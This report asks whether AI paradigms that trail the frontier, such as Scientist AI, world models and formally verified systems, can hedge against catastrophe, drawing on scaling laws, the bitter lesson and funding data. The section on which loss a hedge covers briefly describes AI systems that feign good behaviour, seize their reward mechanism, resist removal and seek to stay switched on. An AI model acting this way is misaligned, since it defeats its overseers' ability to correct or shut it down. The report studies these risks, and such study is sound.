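# Whether AI paradigms that trail the capability frontier hedge against anything

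## What it means for a paradigm to trail, and for it to be a hedge

Nearly all of today's most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers by making the program predict vast amounts of text and then rewarding it for useful behaviour. A much smaller group of researchers, backed by governments, charities and some investors, builds AI in other ways. Some of them expect the standard method to stop producing better systems. Others worry that it will keep working and produce systems nobody can control, and they want an alternative that does not fail in the same way. On either view the alternative is a hedge, but most alternatives are far less capable than the systems whose failure they should cover, so it is unclear whether they can hedge against anything.

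### Paradigms and architectures

In this report, a paradigm is a basic way of building AI. It covers what the system represents, what objective its training optimises and what the system is for. An architecture is only how the network's parts are connected, and engineers can change it without changing anything else.

In image recognition, for example, researchers for years used convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Then they tried transformers, which also underlie chatbots and assume much less about their input. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that transformers pulled ahead only once the training data grew well beyond the million images of ImageNet, the field's standard collection. The architecture changed, but researchers were still training networks to recognise images by learning from very large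 collections of them.

Language models have a standard recipe too. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate its answers and training pushes it towards the ones they rate highly. A developer who replaces the transformer with another network but keeps these three steps has changed only the architecture. Training the network to estimate whether a statement is true, rather than what a person would write next, changes the paradigm, even if the network is still a transformer.

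Some projects are harder to classify. The BOLD lab at the University of Oxford has a research strand called "Beyond backpropagation". Backpropagation calculates how much each adjustable number in a system contributed to an error. A replacement might save a great deal of computing power and still train the same kind of system for the same purpose. The lab's leader, Jakob Foerster, speaks of "new paradigms for learning", but under the definition above, a more efficient way to reach the same objective would not be a new paradigm.

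DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the current paradigm much more broadly, by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Its two examples of a different paradigm are computer emulations of human brains and systems that make minimal use of learning. Most of the alternatives that people now fund would therefore fall inside the current paradigm. This definition is sensible for forecasting where progress will come from, but it is too broad for asking how systems fail, because many of the worries about today's systems start with what their training rewards, and two large neural networks that learn from data can differ completely in that respect.

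### Frontier, lag and parity

The frontier is the set of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A paradigm trails when its best system is clearly less capable than the frontier on the tasks in question, and its lag is the time since the frontier first reached the same capability. If a new system reaches a score in October 2026 that the best general systems first reached in October 2024, its lag on that test is two years. Measuring the lag in time is convenient, but if the frontier speeds up, a paradigm can stay two years behind while the capability gap grows.

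Lag also depends on the task. A chess engine cannot summarise a letter, so it trails any chatbot in general ability, but it does not trail at chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the best engine of 2024 an Elo rating of 3643, against 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak in 2014, the highest rating a human has reached. The Elo formula turns a rating gap *d* into an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half a win, so a gap of 761 points gives the engine an expected score of 98.8 per cent. This compares the engine with people rather than with language models, but it shows how well a system with no general ability can do on one task.

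Proof checkers are a more useful example for safety. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules. It cannot find a proof, but it can check whether the steps follow in one produced by a far more capable system, and its results are about as dependable as software gets.

Parity therefore has to be defined for a particular job. A system has parity for a job if it matches frontier systems on the tasks that matter for that job, even if it is very bad at most other jobs.

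### The candidate paradigms

In April 2025, DeepMind's researchers said they knew of no alternative, mature or nascent, that came close to competing with the current paradigm, though they could not claim to know the whole field. Four candidates come up repeatedly in the debate, and they differ widely in how much of current practice they keep.

Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a predictor meant to have no goals. One part generates theories that explain what it has observed, another answers questions from those theories, and both attach probabilities to their outputs. In training, most text is labeled as something somebody said, and a small number of verified statements are labeled as fact, so that a user can later ask what is true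 instead of what a person would say.

Researchers disagree about how far the proposal departs from current practice. Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in 2026 that he would use the same networks, optimisation method and raw data, and change only the training objective and how the data reaches the network. He does not expect the cost to differ much. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also treat the proposal as a neural network approach, but they see a larger departure because the long-term plan involves training from scratch. They think such systems will likely be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future. Neither estimate was based on a full-scale system, since LawZero was still planning a rough first version at the time of the interview.

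World-model approaches train a system to predict how a scene will change, especially in response to an action. Their best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, who founded the rival company World Labs, calling "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Scientist AI, for example, has a component of the same name that works with written theories. World-model approaches shift the focus from text to space and time, and some drop next-word prediction altogether, but they still learn from data. They also still include an agent, and LeCun wants a world model so that an AI agent can foresee the consequences of its actions.

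Formally verified systems would come with a mathematical proof that the risk they pose stays below a set threshold. The review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes the steps: specify the desired safety outcome rigorously, prove which systems achieve it, and train such systems without losing advanced capabilities. Deep learning makes this hard because nobody understands a large network's reasoning well enough to prove much about it. The review found only two company papers in the category of paradigms that might be safe by design. Bengio also objects that the proof needs a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it does not, and he regards writing one as essentially impossible where people and society are involved.

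Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. The network might read a patient's notes, for instance, while a rule-based reasoner draws the conclusion. To write rules like these in the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer. The rules left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words.

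Of the four, formal verification is the furthest from what the leading companies do, and by Bengio's account Scientist AI is the nearest. Neurosymbolic designs keep the neural network and add a part that works on other principles. World models keep the learning machinery but change what it learns about.

### What a hedge has to do

A hedge is a holding that pays off when the main bet loses. An airline that buys oil contracts makes money on them when the price of oil rises, which is also when its fuel bill goes up.

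People often use "hedge" to mean diversification, or spreading money over assets that do not move together. But assets that usually move independently can fall together in a crisis. In *Is Gold a Hedge or a Safe Haven?*, a study of American, British and German markets, Baur and Lucey (2010) call an asset a hedge if it is uncorrelated with stocks or bonds on average, and a safe haven if it is uncorrelated with them in a crash. They found that gold was both for stocks, though its protection in a crash was short-lived. The protection people would want from an alternative AI paradigm is closer to a safe haven, because its behaviour in an average year hardly matters if it fails in a crisis.

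Insurance, by contrast, pools many similar risks that are roughly independent, such as house fires, and a contract fixes what the insurer will pay after a loss (Edwalds, 2021, *Risk Transfer*). A global AI catastrophe would hit everyone at once, so there would be no pool to spread the risk over and perhaps nobody left to pay claims.

A spare, such as a second copy of a model in another data centre, protects well against a power cut, but it doesn't help if the model has learned a dangerous goal, because the copy has the same goal.

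Edwalds also describes basis risk, the part of a loss that stays with the holder because the hedge does not match it exactly. An airline takes on basis risk when it hedges jet fuel costs with crude oil contracts. This can be most of the problem with AI paradigms, since an alternative may do everything its designers promised and still protect against a different loss from the one that occurs. A hedge is worth roughly *p* × *q* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of the loss, *q* is the chance that the alternative works and is in place given that the loss is happening, and *s* is the share of the damage it then prevents. Being behind the frontier does not change *p*, so the dispute is entirely about whether it reduces *q* or *s* to nearly zero.

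The condition inside *q* concerns failure modes, which Dung and Mai define as conditions in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Some of the seven they examine are technical, such as a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Another is economic. If a safety technique reduces performance too much, developers will not use it, and it fails without being tried. They give the example of a rule against building anything better than the AI of 2010. AI at the 2010 level could not cause a catastrophe, but the rule would protect no one because too many people would have reason to ignore it.

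### Which loss

Whether a paradigm is a hedge depends on which loss it is meant to protect against. There are at least four possibilities, and the people who fund alternative paradigms do not always have the same one in mind.

The investors behind LeCun and others like him are mostly hedging against stalled progress. LeCun said before he left Meta that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. The publication Transformer reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but if it did, a good world model would be worth a fortune. It would be worth much less as protection against catastrophe. DeepMind's researchers point out that if the current paradigm stalls before it reaches dangerous capabilities, there is less need for measures against severe harm. So this hedge pays out when catastrophe is least likely, and a world model that restarted progress would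 bring the danger back.

Governments tend to worry about dependence on a few suppliers. The UK is putting £60 million into two university labs, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. According to Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026), David Barber, who leads the work at UCL, expects its open-source models to reduce dependence on a few providers and strengthen British sovereignty. If an American company cut off access or tripled its prices, a decent open model would let hospitals and ministries carry on, even if it were a year or two behind the frontier. It would not protect against an agent that had escaped its operators' control in another country.

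The same British programme has also targeted ordinary unreliability. When the UK government announced the plan in March 2026, at that stage for a single lab, it listed hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning as problems to solve. A neurosymbolic system that checks every drug dose against a written rule could be an excellent hedge against such errors. But a system can have its facts right and still pursue an aim its operators never intended, and in that case better memory and sounder reasoning make it more dangerous. The programme's goals overlap somewhat with guarding against this danger, because the government also hoped for more transparent systems. People who can see how a system reasons have a better chance of catching a bad aim, but a rule about doses doesn't show them that reasoning.

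From here on, the main concern is the remaining loss, in which capable systems act against human interests with catastrophic results. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that the system satisfies the goal as written but does harm. Even if the goal is specified well, the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training and testing. Or the system may seize control of the mechanism that delivers its rewards, and then have reason to resist anyone who could take that control away. Staying switched on and gaining resources are useful steps toward almost any goal.

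A catastrophe caused by somebody else's system differs from the other losses because it reaches people whichever system they use. A hospital with an unreliable chatbot, or a country with an unfriendly supplier, is better off as soon as it has a substitute good enough for its needs. To help against a catastrophe, the alternative has to restrain or replace the dangerous system, or give people the means to do so.

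Two of the four candidates address this loss directly. Formally verified systems would do so with a proof that their own risk stays below the threshold. Scientist AI would do so partly by serving as a guardrail, a system that estimates whether another system's proposed action is harmful and can block it. Bengio talks of "hedging our bets" against the companies' habit of patching their models, but Scientist AI would be only a partial hedge. He told 80,000 Hours that the safety guarantee he is working towards, which holds only under certain training conditions, covers an AI that does harm of its own accord but not people who use AI to do harm. He now thinks that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than a disaster caused by an AI acting of its own accord.

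## The bitter lesson and what it implies for alternative paradigms

The best-known reason to expect alternative paradigms to stay behind comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton was writing about capability and did not mention safety. But if he is right, and if safety depends on careful human design, then paradigms designed for safety will fall further behind every year, and any hedge that relies on them will become less effective over time.

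### The argument and its cases

Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computer they have now, even though the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. On a fixed computer, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But far more computation becomes available in a little more time than a typical research project lasts, and methods that can use it then overtake methods that can't. He names two that seem to scale without limit: search, which means trying many possibilities, and learning.

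On his account, built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but then performance levels off and the knowledge gets in the way, partly because it complicates a program and makes it harder to speed up with more computation. A team could in principle pursue both approaches, but time spent on one is taken from the other, and people become attached to the one they chose.

His first case is chess, where most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture what people understand about the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search instead. The losing researchers complained that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play.

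The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and the special features of the game, and all of it proved irrelevant or worse once search worked at scale. The winning programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. Self-play turns computation directly into knowledge, since a program can play as many games as the computer has time for.

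In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. These models needed much more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades they came to dominate natural language processing. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

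These cases are good evidence about capability because each has a clear score, such as games won or transcription accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about hedging, because Sutton doesn't discuss whether the losing programs made their mistakes in different situations from the winners, which we would need to know to judge their value as a hedge. He also chose the cases himself, so they show a common pattern rather than a law.

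### Extending the argument to safety

The extension also assumes that guarantees about a system's behaviour come from structure that people design, such as a written rule, a definition of harm or a component whose workings they understand. If Sutton is right about built-in structure, systems with such guarantees will do well at first and then level off, while the frontier keeps improving as computation increases. Safer paradigms would then trail by a growing margin and be able to do fewer jobs each year.

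The added premise is the weak point, because people can design different parts of a system. Sutton objects to building in the contents of thought, such as simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He does not object to choosing a system's objective, and every program he praises has an objective that somebody chose, such as winning at Go. He also favours general methods, and his essay does not mention transformers. So the four candidate paradigms need sorting by whether more computation could improve their performance.

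Scientist AI should pass the bitter lesson's test of whether a method can make use of more computation, since Bengio would keep most of the standard machine-learning methods. People have to verify the statements labeled as fact, but the system generates its own theories, and nothing in the plan limits how much computation it could use.

World models are also consistent with the bitter lesson, because they learn from data how scenes change. The exception would be a model whose designers build in their own ideas about objects and three-dimensional space, which Sutton warns against in nearly those words.

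Whether the bitter lesson counts against a neurosymbolic system depends on who writes its rules. The hand-written medical rules of the 1970s are the kind of work that Sutton says plateaus. The lesson counts much less against a system that learns its rules from data or uses its symbolic half to search through possible arguments.

Only part of formal verification scales with compute. Finding a proof is a search problem, and search is one of Sutton's two scalable methods. But before anyone can prove that a system is safe, people have to specify what "safe" means, and faster computers don't remove that work. As systems take on more kinds of work, the specification has to grow too, and it grows only as fast as people can write it. The extension of the bitter lesson therefore holds here without any assumption about chips or budgets, because the safety guarantee depends on a specification that doesn't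 scale with compute.

Passing this test only means that a method can use more computation. The method may still use that computation less well than frontier methods do, and nobody has trained any of the four at a large enough scale to find out.

### What Sutton said in 2025

Sutton does not accept the common reading of the essay as a case for scaling up language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put that reading to him in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to reach the limits of that data. Systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what works, could then overtake them, and language models would be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

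Patel answered that developers can start with a language model and then train it by trial and error, and he pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton treated mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the world. He agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because people get locked into it. Sutton is predicting from past cases, and the leading companies can avoid this problem in a way the chess researchers didn't, by adding learning from experience to the models they already have.

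Sutton's own version of the lesson conflicts with the design of Scientist AI. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that a system which only predicts has no real goal. Bengio wants a system without goals because he thinks goals are the source of the danger. If Sutton is right, Scientist AI would trail even though it has little human knowledge built in, because it lacks the goal that makes learning work. Sutton's view is more favorable to world models, since a learned model of what follows from each action is one of the four parts of the agent he described. But that agent acts to increase its reward, so the paradigm he expects to win would keep the features that Bengio and colleagues worry about most.

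Sutton also did not claim that the lesson would always hold. Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense once AI systems can do the work of researchers, since the supply of such researchers would grow with computation. Sutton doubted the premise, but he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that 70 years of it need not hold for the next 70. Patel's question matters most for formal verification. If AI systems could draft both specifications and proofs, human labour would hold the approach back less, though people would still have to check that a specification described what they wanted.

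### Brooks and the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thought human ingenuity had moved into designing the network, choosing the training regime and building huge sets of labeled examples, whose labels encode what people want the system to learn. His leading example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making the network learn this, he said, would require many orders of magnitude more computation.

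That example now looks weak because transformers, which have much less of this structure, later performed better. Brooks was right that learning the structure takes more resources, but developers turned out to be willing to use them.

Brooks's broader point holds up better. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including data, electricity and human design. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts and a human brain about 20. He also complained that only very large companies could then afford to train many of the networks in use. On this view, a paradigm can perform worse overall and still be the better choice for a particular job, such as running a small check alongside every action a larger system takes.

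### The hardware lottery

A paradigm may also trail because the available chips suit its rival. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits the existing hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks were at this disadvantage for decades. They then benefited from graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games but which also turned out to be very good at multiplying large tables of numbers.

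Her more recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance collapsed on the specialised chips that now dominate AI. According to figures Hooker cites, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it made commercial sense only if it would be used for more than three years. An unusual design is therefore unlikely to get a suitable chip until it has proved itself, which is hard to do without the chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a later paper, suggests that text diffusion models, a rival to transformers, could also lose out for lack of efficient hardware.

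Scientist AI and most world models would run on the same kinds of networks as frontier models, so they would benefit from the same chips. Rule-based reasoners and proof search would benefit less because they involve more branching and less uniform arithmetic.

Proponents of any losing idea can blame the hardware lottery, which weakens it as a defence. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Researchers can partly answer this question by counting arithmetic operations instead of hours or dollars, which removes some of the advantage an idea gets from suiting the available chips.

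### A constant handicap or a worse slope

Comparisons of this kind usually measure loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the amount above that floor tends to fall with training computation *C* as *k* × *C*^(−*a*). On a graph with logarithmic scales, this amount forms a straight line, where *k* sets the height and *a* sets the steepness.

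Suppose two designs have the same *a* but different *k*. Their lines are parallel, so the weaker design always needs the same multiple of the stronger one's computation to match it, say eight times as much. If both budgets grow at the same steady rate, the weaker design trails the stronger one by a constant amount of time.

If the weaker design has a smaller exponent, *b*, it needs computation proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*) to match a rival trained with computation *C*, so its handicap grows in proportion to *C*^(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a* is 35 per cent larger than *b*, every tenfold increase in the rival's computation more than doubles the handicap. The pessimistic extension of the bitter lesson depends on the lines diverging in this way. If they were parallel, a safer paradigm would still need more computation, but its handicap would not grow.

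*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some designs fall further behind as scale increases, while others trail by a nearly constant ratio. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easier loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, the ratio between the computation the old and new versions needed stayed almost constant. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of notable models, which grow about fourfold a year, the paper estimated that the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 per cent annually.

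That extrapolation goes far beyond the models tested. The largest had about 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and today's leading systems are vastly larger. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and said that better tuning might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Researchers across the field have already spent years tuning transformers.

A redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, has since done much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers across 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The computation required by a transformer's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, grows with the square of the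 text's length. The equivalent computation in an xLSTM grows only in proportion to length, which leaves more of the budget for a larger model.

These results also call for caution, because the team developed the xLSTM and adapted the training recipe from one they had already used for it. Their transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and they measured loss but not performance on practical tasks. Still, anyone who had judged this family of designs by the old LSTM's slope would have given up on it too early.

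Both studies compare architectures trained on the same task, predicting the next word. Neither has comparable curves for Scientist AI, formal verification or the other candidates, and next-word loss would be a poor measure for a system trained to estimate what is true. A small pilot might not help much either. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that matters greatly at scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A funder who sees a trailing paradigm's early results therefore learns how far behind it is now, but much less about how quickly it would improve with scale.

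### Why DeepMind expects the current paradigm to continue

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its planning on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future, and it argues the case in most detail up to 2030. Following Sutton, it argues in part that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress, that all three trends can plausibly continue, and that they should keep producing gains. It cites a projection that power, chips and data would allow a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

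Their other reasons concern money and people. Companies have built their infrastructure for the current paradigm, and universities have trained a workforce for it. As long as it keeps producing results, investors have less reason to back an unproven alternative that would take longer to pay off and might devalue what they have already built. The researchers acknowledge that rising costs make a cheaper paradigm more attractive, but they expect most investment to stay with the current one.

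These are good reasons to expect alternatives to trail, but they are not evidence that an alternative would do worse with equal funding. They also apply less strongly to Scientist AI, which could use much of the same equipment and expertise. An alternative that overtook the frontier could also make existing safety work obsolete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that many of DeepMind's safety plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over.

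DeepMind's figures also complicate Sutton's reliance on cheaper computation, which helps everyone who waits. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while the cost of training frontier systems grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. If both rates held over the same years, cheaper computation accounts for only about a 1.7-fold increase a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A small laboratory can benefit from falling prices by waiting, but it has to find the extra money itself, even if its method scales as well as a transformer.

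## How public research budgets compare with the cost of frontier AI

Governments announce what they grant, and enough is now known about the leading companies' computing bills to estimate the gap. The comparison needs some care because a grant usually has to cover salaries, offices and computing for several years, while the companies' figures cover only computing, either over a year or less or for a single training run.

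### Money for alternative paradigms

Computer Weekly reports that the UK's £60 million for BOLD and SOFAIR covers six years. If the two labs share this equally, each gets £30 million, or about £5 million a year. They also get tens of millions of pounds' worth of time on large computers. The original plan, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, was up to £40 million for one lab, so an equal split gives each lab less than the single lab might have received. Foerster accepts that the UK cannot win by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing power.

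The labs are also a small part of British AI spending. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* puts the national research funder's AI budget at £1.6 billion over four years, or £400 million a year. The two labs together get about £10 million a year.

The nearest thing to public funding for formally verified AI is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has since shifted towards tools for checking software and other output from AI agents.

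LawZero's funding has grown fastest. It had $30 million when it launched in June 2025 and more than $35 million two months later, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, about six times those donations, for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Ministers from both countries justified the grant partly by sovereignty, so protection against catastrophe was not its only purpose.

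Private investors have put in more. The publication Transformer estimated the bets by LeCun and like-minded researchers at billions of dollars. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. Such money does not always fund a different paradigm, because a company can raise it on its founders' reputation before saying how it will build anything.

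### What frontier developers spend on computing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and took 246 million hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI also lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, though companies may have done larger runs since without disclosing them. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive run on record up to July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

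The final training run is only a small part of what a new model costs. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs accounted for 23 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, and 12 per cent of the $216 million Z.ai spent.

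A company that follows the frontier with the same methods can skip some experiments because others have already published or leaked the results. Researchers who change the training objective have to run many of those experiments themselves, which puts alternative paradigms at a disadvantage.

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to a calculation from its stock market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its computing bill for all purposes was $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users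 explorer* (2026). If research and training took about half of that, as in 2025, OpenAI would spend around $25 billion on them.

At about $1.35 to the pound and 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the sums compare as follows.

| What the money is for | US dollars | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two UK labs (£60m, plus computing time) | $81 million | Six years | Computer Weekly |
| Safeguarded AI (£59m) | $80 million | Whole programme | ARIA |
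| LawZero, early donations | Over $35 million | Raised by August 2025 | Hemmadi |
| LawZero, government money (up to C$300m) | Up to $216 million | Announced September 2026 | LawZero |
| MiniMax, research computing | $141 million | Year to September 2025 | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, research computing | $216 million | Year to June 2025 | Denain and Wu |
| Grok 4, one training run | $490 million | Single run | Epoch AI |
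| OpenAI, research computing | $5 billion | 2024 | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | First half of 2026 | Tom's Hardware |

At the rate Anthropic was spending on research computing in early 2026, six years of funding for both UK labs would last about two and a half days, and LawZero's new funding would last about a week. LawZero's new funding also roughly equals what Z.ai, which now makes some of the best openly available models, spent on research computing in a year.

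### Why capital spending is the wrong comparison

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, a figure that often appears in these comparisons. It measures something different from the £60 million, so the ratio of nearly ten thousand to one between them is not a like-for-like comparison.

Most of the investment goes to things other than research on frontier models. Companies also use the new data centres to answer users' questions, choose which posts and advertisements people see, and run other companies' software. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity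 goes to its cloud business. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some capital spending also goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

A company pays for a data centre upfront and uses it for years, so only part of the price belongs to any one year's research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from cloud companies, so adding their rental bills to the cloud companies' investments counts some of the same machines twice.

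The fair comparison for capital spending is with government spending on computers. Canada is offering up to C$890 million for public AI computing infrastructure, according to the law firm Torys (2026). That is about $640 million, or one sixtieth of the $38 billion that Epoch AI gives as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Researchers from many fields will share the Canadian machines, so an alternative paradigm would get only part of them.

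### Turning the gap into a lag

Suppose a trailing paradigm has *k* times less effective compute than the frontier. Effective compute means the amount of computation adjusted for how well a method uses it. If frontier compute grows *g*-fold a year, then *t* years ago it was smaller by a factor of *g*^*t*. The frontier was at the trailing paradigm's present level when *g*^*t* = *k*, so the lag is

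*t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from fourfold to sixfold, which gives these lags in years:

| Compute gap *k* | *g* = 4 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
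| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the spending gap, a large gap in money can correspond to a fairly short lag in years. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory needs five times as much compute to shorten its lag by one year. Inefficiency adds to the lag in the same way, so a paradigm that needs eight times as much computation for the same result falls a further 1.3 years behind, whatever its budget.

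Anthropic's research computing ran at about $12 billion a year in early 2026. If everyone pays the same price for chips, a UK lab with $10 million of computing a year, counting its free machine time, would have about 1,200 times less and, by the formula, would trail by 4.4 years. If LawZero spent half its government money on computing over three years, it would have $36 million a year and trail by 3.6 years. A start-up that did the same with $1 billion would trail by 2.7 years. These estimates account only for spending, and exclude any saving from other people's work or any loss from a less efficient method.

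A lab with a fixed budget falls further behind the frontier each year. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, but the frontier grows fivefold a year, so the gap *k* still multiplies by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, every year. The lag therefore grows by ln 3.4 / ln 5 years, or about nine months, every year. A lab that starts 4.4 years behind and has the same budget for six years ends up almost nine years behind.

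Frontier growth may slow before then. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have little share left to gain, growing at the recent pace would require annual investment to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A slowdown would make the capability gap widen more slowly. At first it would have little effect on the lag in years, which is counted from the date the frontier passed the lab's current level.

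The formula also depends on who can use new algorithms. Epoch AI's fivefold figure counts only computation. If, for illustration, better algorithms also tripled every year what each unit of computation could achieve, frontier effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and a hundredfold gap would mean a lag of only 1.7 years. But this assumes that the trailing paradigm can use every improvement as soon as the frontier does. If it can use none of them, its algorithmic disadvantage triples every year, on top of any difference in budgets.

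### What shortens the lag

Companies that follow the frontier with the same methods lag much less than the formula predicts from their budgets. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai did in an overlapping year. The formula converts that ratio to a lag of 1.9 years. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared models' hacking and other cyber skills and found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models. On general capability, open models have trailed by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since those accounts, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, under the formula, a lag of six or seven months corresponds to an effective spending gap of only about 2.4 times.

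Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little computing power keep up with richer ones. One way is to copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But richer companies can copy ideas too, and a company that learns of an idea when a rival launches a model still needs months to train a model that uses it.

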